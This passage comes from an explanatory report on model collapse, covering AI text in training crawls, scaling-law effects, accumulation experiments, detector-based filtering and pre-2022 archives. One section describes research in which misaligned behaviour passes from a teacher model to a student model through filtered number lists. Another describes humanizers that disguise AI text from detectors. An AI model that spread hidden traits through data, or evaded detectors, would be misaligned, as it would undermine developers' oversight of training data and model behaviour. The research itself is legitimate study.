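In the bell curve example, this bias reduces variance quickly. Suppose each generation draws from a curve with only 90% of the fitted variance, and the fit corrects for sample size. After ten generations, the expected variance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original. Roughly the same loss took 100 generations in the first worked example, and here a larger sample does not reduce it. A lab with trillions of tokens of model output could therefore still lose variety quickly if the people who generated the text had favoured safe, typical wording.

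### Rare facts and scaling laws

Developers care about lost facts partly because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out what AI text does to these laws. In their simplest case, a model can answer a question only if the answer was in its training data, and the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow a pattern like this. If the text comes from a generator that produces only the k most common items, the error after training on T samples is approximately

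E ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1)),

leaving out constant factors. The first term shrinks as the developer adds text, but the second does not depend on T at all. With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, the second term is 0.01, and the first falls to the same level at a million samples. After that, more text from the same generator hardly helps.

The cut-off k can come from generation settings or from a finite training set, because a generator that learned from T₀ samples covers only about T₀^(1/β) items. When each generation trains on the previous one's output, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations. This is much less dramatic than gibberish but could be worse for a developer, because a model can still write well after extra training data has stopped improving it.

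Dohmatob and colleagues tested this with Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it the first 96 tokens of passages from a larger WikiText collection, had it write the next 32, and trained the next model on those 32 tokens. The first generation's output was still useful as training data, though less so than the original text, and the second generation's was much less useful. They also trained small models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Models trained on another model's answers failed to learn some of the rarer divisors that models trained on correct answers had learned.

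One of their theorems shows that, in the simple model, a developer can restore the scaling law by adding real text about items just beyond the cut-off. Adding text only about far rarer items does not restore it, because this leaves a gap between the cut-off and those items. Buying only obscure monographs might therefore do little to repair a model trained on AI text. A general library should do better, because it covers common, uncommon and very rare subjects.

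### Newer tests on language models

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) repeated the replacement experiment on eight newer language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the current model continued 4,200 short prompts from Wikipedia, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those. They measured variety by the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique.

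In seven of the models, this fraction fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 within three generations, mainly because of a software setting. Programs pick tokens using a stream of random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. With one fixed seed, the widely used program vLLM gave every prompt in a batch the same stream and reused it in the next generation. The stream happened to favour some words across the whole batch, fine-tuning made those words more probable, and the same stream then favoured them again. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed, the fraction stayed at or above 0.98 in all seven models.

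Some damage remained after the fault was removed. Five of the eight models drifted slowly, and by the third generation the perplexity of their text, as measured by an older model, was between a third higher and about twice as high as at the start. The other three became incoherent. Two Qwen models began producing lists of words and switching languages, and IBM's Granite model eventually wrote strings of brackets and punctuation. Most of these results come from a single run per model, and Liu and Han did not test whether a different fine-tuning method would have prevented the incoherence.

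This result casts some doubt on earlier reports of very fast collapse. Liu and Han found signs of the same duplication in the published data of one peer-reviewed study, though they did not show that it changed the study's conclusions. The duplication probably does not explain the jackrabbits, since ordinary beam search does not draw random numbers.

*SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence that code models degrade when they train on their own output, and that language models can stay fluent while losing facts. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) sets up a test of whether repeated training on synthetic text strengthens social biases.

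Researchers also disagree about how to start training each generation. *SIGMA* (2026) compares restarting from the same base model with continuing from the previous generation's weights, and treats continuing as closer to real practice. But Schaeffer and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no frontier model has inherited its predecessor's weights. The choice may not matter much, since Liu and Han tried both methods with one model and found the same variety and perplexity after three generations.

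### The photocopy comparison

People often compare model collapse to making a photocopy of a photocopy, which fits replacement fairly well. Each copy is made from the last one instead of the original, fine detail is lost first, and marks from the machine build up, like the cross-hatching on the generated faces. News reports made the process sound faster and more certain than the experiments show. Gizmodo wrote in 2024 that models can turn original content into "irredeemable gibberish over just a few generations". Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* explained more carefully that collapse does not mean AI systems would simply stop working. Some small models did become incoherent within three generations, but when each prompt had its own seed, most of the small models that Liu and Han tested did not.

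A model trained on a larger sample loses less detail per generation, except for facts that appear only a few times, whereas a photocopier loses detail at about the same rate however many pages it copies. If developers pretrain a new model about once a year, the 100 generations in the worked example would take a century.

The comparison is closer to a different process, in which one fixed model rewrites a text and then keeps rewriting its own version. This is not model collapse, because no training takes place. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this need not reduce the variety of sentences and might even increase it.

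Most of the experiments also lack any real selection of text. On the web, people discard bad drafts, correct mistakes and choose what to publish, and developers filter what they collect. This could keep errors from building up, but it could also reduce variety if everyone prefers the same kind of text, as happened with the image models. The web also contains output from many models, whereas most experiments follow a single one. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found little research on the long-term effects of this mixing.

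The researchers also tested only language models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, and they fine-tuned existing models on small collections of text instead of pretraining new ones on trillions of tokens. Larger models might preserve rare facts better or copy errors more faithfully, but these experiments can't show which.

The least realistic assumption in the strictest experiments is that all the earlier text disappears. From the second generation on, those experiments trained models only on model output. On the web, the earlier text is still available alongside model output, and Visokay and colleagues found signs of AI in about a quarter of the pages in the August 2026 crawl.

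## What happens when AI text is mixed with human text

The runaway damage in the replacement experiments largely disappears when researchers keep the earlier text and add each model's output to it, a method they call accumulation. AI text in a mixed corpus can still do harm, mainly because a model may learn less from it than from the same amount of human writing. The difference depends on the kind of AI text, and nobody seems to have measured it well for ordinary AI-written web pages.

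### Keeping the earlier data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. A linear regression model predicts a number by multiplying each of d inputs by a weight and adding the results. The first model learns its weights from T real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then predicts new answers for the same inputs, the researchers add fresh noise with the same variance, and the next model learns from the result.

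Under replacement, each model sees only the newest answers, so it inherits its predecessor's error and adds an equal amount of its own. After n generations, the expected squared error is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n.

The fraction is the first model's error, so the tenth model has ten times as much.

Under accumulation, the nth model trains on n sets of answers. The older sets alone would lead it back to the previous model's weights, and the newest set scatters around those same weights. Only the new noise moves the estimate. Because the new set is 1/n of the data, its noise moves the weights 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error:

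E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets is always less than π²/6, or about 1.64. The error therefore stays below about 1.64 times its first value however many generations follow, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

Accumulation also gives later models more data. To see whether this explained the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues calculated the error when the old data is replaced each generation by a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The error still grows without limit, but more slowly than under ordinary replacement, roughly with the logarithm of the number of generations.

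The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. For comparison, the last column assumes that all the new answers are real.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing synthetic set | Accumulation | Only real data, same growing amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

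By the tenth generation, a developer who accumulates data has ten times as much as at the start, but the model's error is 55% higher. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error by 90%. Accumulation prevents runaway error here, but the synthetic data still make the model worse, so a developer who could identify them should discard them.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the result beyond linear regression. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, worked out what accumulation does to the shrinking bell curve. If each generation adds n numbers, the expected variance no longer goes to zero but settles at

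σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n).

With n = 100, that is about 98% of the original variance. The mean also settles, typically about 0.13 standard deviations from its starting value.

Developers also train on text from other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of its own. A model trained only on synthetic data can remain stable if the model that supplies its data learned from stable sources. On the web, older human text could be such a source, as long as developers keep using it.

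### Tests on small language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The original text was TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of stories at kindergarten reading level. In each generation, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch, either on the new collection alone or on the new and earlier text together.

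The smallest model began with a loss of 1.82 on held-out original stories. (Loss is the average of −log p, so lower is better.) By the fourth generation, loss had risen to 2.39 under replacement and fallen to 1.74 under accumulation. A growing but wholly synthetic collection gave 2.18. With a setting that strongly favours likely words, loss rose to 5.82 under replacement but was 1.75 under accumulation. The larger models showed the same pattern at the standard setting.

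The fall from 1.82 to 1.74 doesn't show that the synthetic stories were as good as the originals, because one pass over four times as much text also means four times as many training steps. With a fifth of the stories, one pass over the originals gave a loss of 2.56, and adding three generations of synthetic stories reduced it to 2.28. Three passes over the originals alone lowered the loss more, to 1.99.

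GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so this experiment contained no human stories. It tests whether repeated training stays stable, but provides little evidence about what a model loses when AI text replaces human text. Stories for small children also contain few obscure facts for a model to lose.

Some detail did disappear in a related experiment with photographs of faces. Under accumulation, error rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but seldom had glasses or accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses from a photograph that included them, which suggests that it had learned to generate them but rarely did so unprompted.

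Kazdan and colleagues tried both methods on larger models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of chatbot answers. Over ten generations, loss rose under replacement and stayed roughly level under accumulation.

Neither full accumulation nor replacement quite matches practice. A developer can't keep training on everything ever published, so Kazdan and colleagues tested a third method, in which all the data accumulate but each new model trains on a random sample of fixed size. In five settings, including pretraining on TinyStories, the error was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off. Of the three methods, this is probably the closest to what a developer with a fixed budget does as the web grows.

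They also tested how much synthetic data helps a model. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on between 128 and 12,000 original examples, mixed with up to tens of thousands that the model had produced after earlier fine-tuning. With 1,024 originals or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic examples helped. With more originals, adding synthetic examples almost always raised the loss, and removing all of them sometimes helped more than doubling the number of originals did.

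This result is more worrying for pretraining than the accumulation results, since a developer with trillions of tokens of human text is surely above any such threshold. But the threshold comes from one small model learning one narrow task from its own output, so it may not carry over to pretraining.

### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict the accumulation result. They show that a small, fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their main proof also uses linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. A share p of the examples is synthetic and follows slightly wrong weights. The average squared gap between the synthetic answers and the correct ones, leaving out noise, is c². When the number of examples n is much larger than the number of weights d, the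 error is roughly

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c².

Adding data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error levels off at p²c² unless the synthetic share goes to zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight in training doesn't solve this, because the best weight for them also approaches zero as the data grow.

Discussions of this result often quote a very small share of synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026), for example, states that as little as 0.1% can halt progress. That figure is only an illustration, because the formula contains no threshold. The error levels off at a value that depends on the square of the share, and at 0.1% that value is a millionth of c².

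The amount of data needed to reach it also depends on the share of AI text, p. If c² equals σ², the two terms are the same size when n = d/p². That is a million examples per weight at a share of 0.1%, 10,000 at 1%, and about 17 at 24%, the estimated share of pages with AI text in the August 2026 crawl. The theory therefore gives little reason to worry about traces of AI text, but more reason to worry about a crawl where about a quarter of the pages contain it.

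The two proofs are compatible because they address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error grows without limit, and Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as data are added. In the accumulation example, error stays bounded but doesn't fall.

The accumulation proof and *Strong Model Collapse* also assume different kinds of flaws in the synthetic data. In the accumulation proof, each model's mistakes come from random noise and shrink if every generation has more examples. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the gap c² stays the same however large the training set is. A language model's stock phrases and factual errors probably include both kinds of flaws, and c² should fall if newer models write more like humans.

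*Strong Model Collapse* also defines synthetic data very broadly, as any training data that follow a different pattern from the test data. By that definition, a nineteenth-century novel would count as synthetic if the test were on modern prose, and a fixed share of old novels in the training data would also stop a model from improving. Real language models probably cope better with both old novels and AI text because they can use context. The regression model cannot tell which source an example came from, whereas a language model can learn that sentences in a Victorian novel continue differently from those in a news report.

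The experiments with real networks gave weaker support than the proof. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on simple children's stories, used it to generate more, and mixed the two sets in different proportions. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expected a plateau to follow but did not report one for these mixtures. In simple networks that recognise handwritten digits, the improvement levelled off as the synthetic share rose.

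Using larger models may not solve the problem. In one experiment with language models trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

### The dispute over definitions

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In their 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues sort the eight definitions they found into three overlapping groups. Some definitions concern rising error on real data, some changes in the variety or accuracy of a model's output, and one how much a model gains from additional data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, which belongs to the first group. *Strong Model Collapse* is mostly about gains from additional data, so a model could count as collapsed by that measure but not by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' definition.

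*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to judging collapse by average error at all. A lab can't afford to repeat a whole series of training runs and average the results, so it cares about the one series it runs. The paper therefore defines collapse by the probability that a single series ends up far from the truth. The choice of measure can matter a good deal. In the bell curve example, the average variance stayed constant although the variance in almost every individual run went to zero. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (late 2025) observed that the field still had no general definition of collapse.

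To judge what will happen in practice, Schaeffer and colleagues propose giving more weight to studies with realistic conditions. In their view, computing power and the amount and quality of data are rising, and synthetic text is accumulating alongside human text, whose share is falling. Under those conditions, they don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how fast, and they think scaling laws may change.

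The forecast is reasonable, but it isn't an independent review of the accumulation experiments, because Schaeffer co-wrote the Gerstgrasser and Kazdan papers and Kazdan co-wrote the position paper. The position paper also notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had connected other kinds of collapse, such as the loss of rare material, to the way data build up over time. The reassuring results mostly concern average loss, which can stay almost level while a model loses information that few test passages mention.

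### Models trained on real web crawls

Hugging Face came closer to testing contamination as it actually occurs. While building FineWeb, it trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 crawls. It applied basic filtering and removed duplicates, trained each model on 27 billion tokens from a single crawl, and then tested the models on a set of benchmarks.

Hugging Face estimated the spread of AI text by counting phrases that ChatGPT often used, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was nearly constant until a crawl from spring 2023 and then rose steeply. The models trained on the last few crawls did well on the benchmarks. Hugging Face concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm in training runs of this size and might even help, but that its effect could be different in much larger runs.

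This is useful evidence because the AI text was whatever people had actually published. But it is quite old. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that roughly 6% of pages contained AI text in early 2024, about a quarter of the share in August 2026. The crawls also differed in other ways. Some had done much better than others long before ChatGPT, for reasons Hugging Face could not find, so a small harm from AI text could easily have gone unnoticed. Standard benchmarks also test common knowledge more than obscure facts.

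Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with crawls from 2026. A better test would be to train one model on a recent crawl and another on the same crawl, but with the pages that a detector flags as AI-generated replaced by human text from the same kinds of sites. That would separate the effect of AI text from other changes between crawls.

### Deliberate mixtures

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on controlled mixtures of Common Crawl pages and synthetic text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in clear, encyclopedia-like English, turning pages into questions and answers, or writing new textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

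At larger data budgets, training on a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on ordinary pages alone. Training on rewritten pages alone had no such advantage. In tests of synthetic shares from 0.5% to 100%, the best share for rewritten text settled at around 30%.

A model trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse than one trained on web pages. In the main experiments, which used 1-billion-parameter models, a mixture with one-third textbook text overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds stayed behind. The advantage of the one-third mixture seemed to shrink as models grew. For smaller models and smaller amounts of training data, the best share of textbook text was often below 5%.

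The likely explanation is that a rewritten page still contains what a person wrote, while a new chapter contains only what the model had already learned. Rewriting also cleaned up the ordinary pages, which were unfiltered and rather messy. A lab that already filters its crawl well might gain less from rewriting.

Stronger models did not always produce better training text. Pages that an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote were more useful for training than those from a 3-billion-parameter model, but pages from a 70-billion-parameter model were no better than the 8-billion model's, and were worse in the encyclopedia style. AI text on the web may therefore not become better training material just because the models that write it improve.

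Kang and colleagues show that synthetic text doesn't always make a model worse, at least for one round of training at these sizes, but they don't show that contamination is harmless. They generated their synthetic text from known prompts and filtered it lightly, whereas a crawler collects whatever people post. An article that someone wrote and then polished with a chatbot is probably more like the rewritten pages. A search-bait article that a chatbot produced from a keyword is more like the textbook chapters, though probably less carefully written. Studies of AI text on the web don't measure the proportions of these two kinds well enough to predict the overall effect.

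The researchers also measured average loss, mostly on general English text, and did not test rare knowledge separately. The synthetic sets had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web pages. The mixtures still did well, but average loss would barely change if a few thousand unusual names disappeared.

### Traits hidden in model-written data

A model can also pick up another model's habits from text that has nothing to do with them. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published a fuller version in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In the main experiment, they told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right number format, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite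 animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

Harmful traits spread the same way. The researchers fine-tuned one teacher on insecure computer code, which made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students with ordinary teachers. Training on worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after the researchers removed wrong answers and anything that looked malicious.

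If this happened in pretraining, removing every bad sentence from a crawl would not be enough. But a student reliably picked up the preference only from a teacher built on the same base model, or on one that behaved almost identically. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the two models start with the same parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates the teacher's output on any data will move in a similar direction. The proof does not cover models that start from different parameters.

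A new pretraining run normally starts from random weights, so this mechanism should not pass traits from older chatbots to a new model through web text. The experiments also used less varied data than the web, since every example in a student's fine-tuning set came from one teacher.

The effect may be narrower still. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Much of the original evidence came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so the paper studies openly available models instead. Subliminal learning is a concern for labs that fine-tune a model on the output of a closely related model, but it is a poor reason to buy old books for pretraining.

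### Harm at realistic shares

Dilution is the most certain harm at the shares of AI text found on the web. A fact that would appear once, on average, in an all-human sample of fixed size has a 37% chance of being absent. If AI text that never mentions the fact takes up 24% of the sample, that chance rises to 47%. In a corpus that pools old and new crawls and contains 6% AI text, the chance is 39%. A fact that would appear ten times on average is almost never missing at either share of AI text.

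This loss doesn't build up over generations as it does under replacement. The page that states the fact is still in the older crawls, where the next developer can find it. The risk grows only if the AI share of the sample grows or if developers stop using older text.

Dilution alone would also be fairly easy to fix. If every AI page were useless but harmless, a developer using the August 2026 crawl would need about a third more pages to get the same amount of human writing. The problem is bigger if AI text makes a model worse, as it did in the fine-tuning experiment with plentiful original data, and smaller if much of it resembles the rewritten pages that helped. Researchers have found both effects in small models, but no published experiment has shown which is larger for the AI text in a 2026 crawl.

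## Archives and filters as other sources of clean text

A developer can get text free of AI writing without buying books. Web crawls, copies of Wikipedia and scanned library collections from before 2022 contain almost no AI writing, and a filter can remove much, but not all, of it from newer text.

### The low-background steel comparison

People usually compare text from before ChatGPT to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions. Steelmaking uses large amounts of air or oxygen, and after 1945 traces of radioactive material from bomb tests passed from the air into new steel. The traces were harmless in a bridge, but they could mask the faint signals that particle detectors measure. Detector builders therefore looked for older steel, some of it from the warships that German crews sank at Scapa Flow in 1919.

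According to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025), the artist and programmer Kyle McDonald applied the idea to AI training data in a post on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. The programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website named after the steel. It lists collections from before the spread of AI text that developers can use without cutting up books, such as a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's library of out-of-copyright books, and a store of open-source code that GitHub put in an Arctic mine.

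Pre-AI text is like steel made before nuclear testing in that a buyer who knows when it was made doesn't need to test it. The comparison works less well for scarcity, because steel from a sunken ship can go into only one detector, while any number of labs can copy a 2021 web crawl. Fallout also got into new steel everywhere, whereas AI text is on only some pages.

The steel shortage eased. Most countries stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere after a treaty in 1963, radiation levels fell, and ordinary new steel is now good enough for most instruments. For the most sensitive ones, Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* reports that custom-made low-background steel and titanium can replace metal from old ships. The AI share of the web is still rising, but developers could likewise produce clean text by paying people to write it or by filtering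 what they collect.

### Text saved before 2022

Common Crawl's free snapshots go back to 2008. Its 2021 crawls preserve pages as they were the year before ChatGPT's release. They contain spam, machine translations and perhaps a little output from early language models, but ISBNdb's "structural guarantee" applies to them about as well as to a book from 2021.

A page's own date is a much weaker guarantee than the date recorded by an archive. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues warn in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that developers can't always rely on date stamps, because people can easily change them. This is a serious problem for a page collected today but dated 2019, since its owner may have rewritten it last week. It matters much less for an archived copy, whose date comes from the archive. Developers can also check the archived file against copies that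 other people downloaded at the time.

Dated copies are plentiful. The digital-rights group EFF says the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds more than one trillion pages, though these include recent pages and repeated copies of the same page. Libraries have also scanned older books, including those in the Harvard collection.

The main objection to the idea that labs buy books for their purity is that archives also contain AI-free text. A lab that wanted only AI-free text would start with the archives, because copying a file is far cheaper than buying, shipping, cutting up and scanning a book. Most established labs probably have the files already. A book that nobody has scanned may contain text that no archive has, but that is a reason to buy books for more text rather than for cleaner text.

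Text in the archives is still clean even though developers have already used it. A new model has to learn from the old text again, whatever earlier models learned from it. Previous use is a problem only for a lab that needs more text than the archives contain.

A crawl from 2021 also contains nothing about later events, research or software, so a model trained only on it would be badly out of date. A book from 1994 is even older, so this is a reason to look for recent human writing instead of old books. Such writing may be getting harder to archive. EFF reported in March 2026 that the *New York Times* had begun blocking the Internet Archive's crawler with technical measures that go beyond robots.txt, the file sites use to ask crawlers to stay away. If other publishers do the same, the public record of journalism from 2026 could be thinner than the record from 2021.

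### Unequal access for newcomers

The third reply concerns competition. In 2023 one of Shumailov's co-authors predicted on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that AI text would make it harder to train new models by scraping the web, which would give an advantage to firms that had already scraped it. He wrote that AI startups were already "hammering the Internet Archive for training data".

Burden and colleagues argue that a company that collected its data before 2022 has a corpus that is almost certainly clean, while a company that starts later collects more AI text each year. If the newcomer's models are worse as a result, it will struggle to win customers. The more popular the established companies' products become, the more AI text their users put online. Burden and colleagues think the newcomer may be unable to buy clean data, because the owners may refuse to sell it.

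This seems too pessimistic for public web pages, since newcomers can download Common Crawl's old snapshots as freely as Google can. It is more persuasive for text that was never public. Companies that ran email, messaging or grammar-checking services before 2022 hold large amounts of human writing that no rival can collect. But privacy law may prevent them from training on much of it, and they could cite the same law as a reason not to share it.

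European competition law offers newcomers only limited help. Under the EU's main rule against abuse of market power, a company claiming access to a rival's data must show that the rival dominates its market and is hindering others by withholding the data. The claim fails if the rival has a good justification. Such cases are slow and depend on disputed evidence, so a startup that relies on venture capital is unlikely to build its business around winning one. Germany added a rule on access to data in 2021, but Burden and colleagues write that it has yet to prove effective.

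They suggest that a trusted body, such as an international organisation, could hold clean datasets and charge developers each time they train on them. Non-commercial researchers might pay little or nothing, and the main data contributors would receive part of the fees. The idea resembles licensing patents that every manufacturer needs to meet a technical standard.

Second-hand books are one source of pre-2022 text that the established AI companies don't control. A new lab with enough money could therefore have good reason to buy them, but only if it needed more text than the public archives could provide.

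### How a filter works

Developers filter a recent crawl by scoring every document with an AI-text detector and discarding those above a threshold. They commonly set the threshold so that only 1% of text known to be written by people, such as pages from 2019, scores above it. The filter still discards some human-written documents and keeps AI text that scores below the threshold.

If s is the AI share before filtering, the share afterwards is

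s(1 − TPR) / [s(1 − TPR) + (1 − s)(1 − FPR)],

where TPR and FPR are again the shares of AI and human documents that the detector flags.

The result of filtering depends heavily on how people used AI. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites tests of two detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detectors caught 91% to 94% of the text that a model generated directly, but only 15% to 31% of the human text that a model rewrote. Suppose a corpus has 1 million documents of equal length, 20% of them AI text, and a detector catches 92% of the generated documents and 23% of the rewritten ones.

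| Kind of AI text in the corpus | AI documents removed | AI documents left | Human documents removed | AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All generated directly | 184,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2.0% |
| Half generated, half rewritten | 115,000 | 85,000 | 8,000 | 9.7% |
| All rewritten from human text | 46,000 | 154,000 | 8,000 | 16.3% |

A filter therefore works well against articles pasted straight from a chatbot and poorly against human writing that a chatbot polished. That weakness may matter less than the last row suggests, because polished text may be less damaging than fully generated text. Kang and colleagues found rewritten pages more useful for training than chapters a model had written from keywords.

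False positives remove human text from the corpus. At the 28.5% false-positive rate that Visokay and colleagues found for pages mixing English with another language, the filter in the example would discard 228,000 human documents, more than all the AI documents in the corpus. If all the AI text was generated directly, its share would still fall to 2.7%, so the corpus would be quite clean but much smaller. The losses would also fall mostly on particular sites and languages, so a carelessly applied filter could remove the kind of rare text that people fear losing through model collapse.

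Filtering text with a detector takes little computation compared with training. Running a detector takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training a model takes about 6. Scanning a token with a 150-million-parameter detector therefore takes about 0.05% as much computation as training a 100-billion-parameter model on it. Even scanning ten tokens for every one kept would add only about 0.5% to the computation used for training.

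Some quality filters might do the opposite and favour pages that read like chatbot answers, because of the examples they were trained on. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, describes the filter behind a public corpus called DCLM. Its developers trained it to tell good documents from ordinary web text, using examples of good documents that included model-written instructions and popular Reddit explanations. *Gaperon* tested such filters for a different preference, towards pages containing test questions, and found that the DCLM filter strongly favoured them.

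### Detection as a guard against collapse

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested whether a detector can protect a model when nobody knows which documents are human-written. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million) on the WikiText-2 articles. They then used the current model to continue 256-token Wikipedia passages for another 256 tokens each, mixed this output with human-written articles, and fine-tuned the original model again on the mixture. They repeated the process for nine generations.

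Their detector was a small model, ModernBERT, which they trained on human text and on the output of 27 language models. It correctly classified 95% of documents that resembled its training data. On unfamiliar kinds of text, with GPT-4 as the AI writer, its accuracy was 86%.

They didn't use a hard threshold. They drew the training documents at random, with a weight for each document proportional to

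(1 − q)^b,

where q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote it. The exponent b, which corrects for the detector's tendency to suspect machines, works out at about 7.5. A document with a score of 0.2 is then about 35 times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.5, and a document with 0.9 almost never gets in. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision on borderline documents, but the model sees some documents several times.

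When GPT-2 trained only on its own output, using plain random sampling, its perplexity on real Wikipedia text doubled from 29.3 to 58.6 over the nine generations. In a mixture that was mostly about one-third human, it rose only to 31.8, and to 29.7 when the detector weighted the draw. Keeping human text in the mixture prevented most of the increase, and the detector prevented most of the rest. SmolLM2's perplexity rose less in the same mixture, with a setting that favours likely words, going from 13.4 to 14.0 without the detector and to 13.6 with it.

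When the mixture had equal amounts of human and AI text, the weighted draw gave better results than training on the human articles alone, which is what a perfect filter would leave. Drayson and colleagues take this as a sign that well-chosen AI text is useful. But they drew 1.5 times as many documents as the mixture contained. Counting repeats, the model trained on three times as many documents as it did with human articles alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

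The experiment shows that an imperfect detector can be good enough, at least for small models and fine-tuning. It was probably an easy case for the detector, though. The AI text came from two weak models, and without the weighted draw it became easier to detect with each generation as it drifted from human writing. Articles written by a 2026 chatbot and edited by a person are a harder test.

### Disguised and jointly written text

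Some people disguise AI text with "humanizers", programs that rewrite it so that detectors classify it as human. Wang and colleagues examined the output of 11 commercial humanizers from October 2026. Seven commercial detectors rated the rewritten texts, on average, 13% to 96% likely to be human, depending on the humanizer.

Wang and colleagues also took 92 passages from US federal agencies, collected versions that models had rewritten in a stereotypical AI style, and ran those versions through an open humanizer. The best of five detectors was Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between given answers. They asked it who had produced each text. With a threshold that flagged 5% of the human originals, Jev caught 73% of the AI rewrites and 57% of the humanized ones. Binoculars caught 5% and 8%, so it hardly distinguished them from human writing. The results somewhat overstate Jev's accuracy,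 because the threshold was set on the test passages themselves. At a standard threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 24% of the human originals.

AI-generated text can also escape detection without any disguise. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that commercial detectors often classify text from base models as human-written. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

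Text that people and models write together raises a different problem, because it is unclear what the right answer would be. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write more than 350 texts, most with a model's help, and recorded every edit and prompt. This let them trace each token to the person, the model or both, as when a model corrects a person's sentence.

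Even with this record, whether a text counts as AI-generated depends on the definition. If a model wrote 40% of an essay's tokens, the essay counts as AI text under a 30% limit and as human text under a 50% limit. Another rule labels each sentence separately. A third labels text by whether its phrases occur in a large collection of human writing, regardless of who wrote it. Dycke and colleagues found that detectors often perform well under some of these definitions and badly under others.

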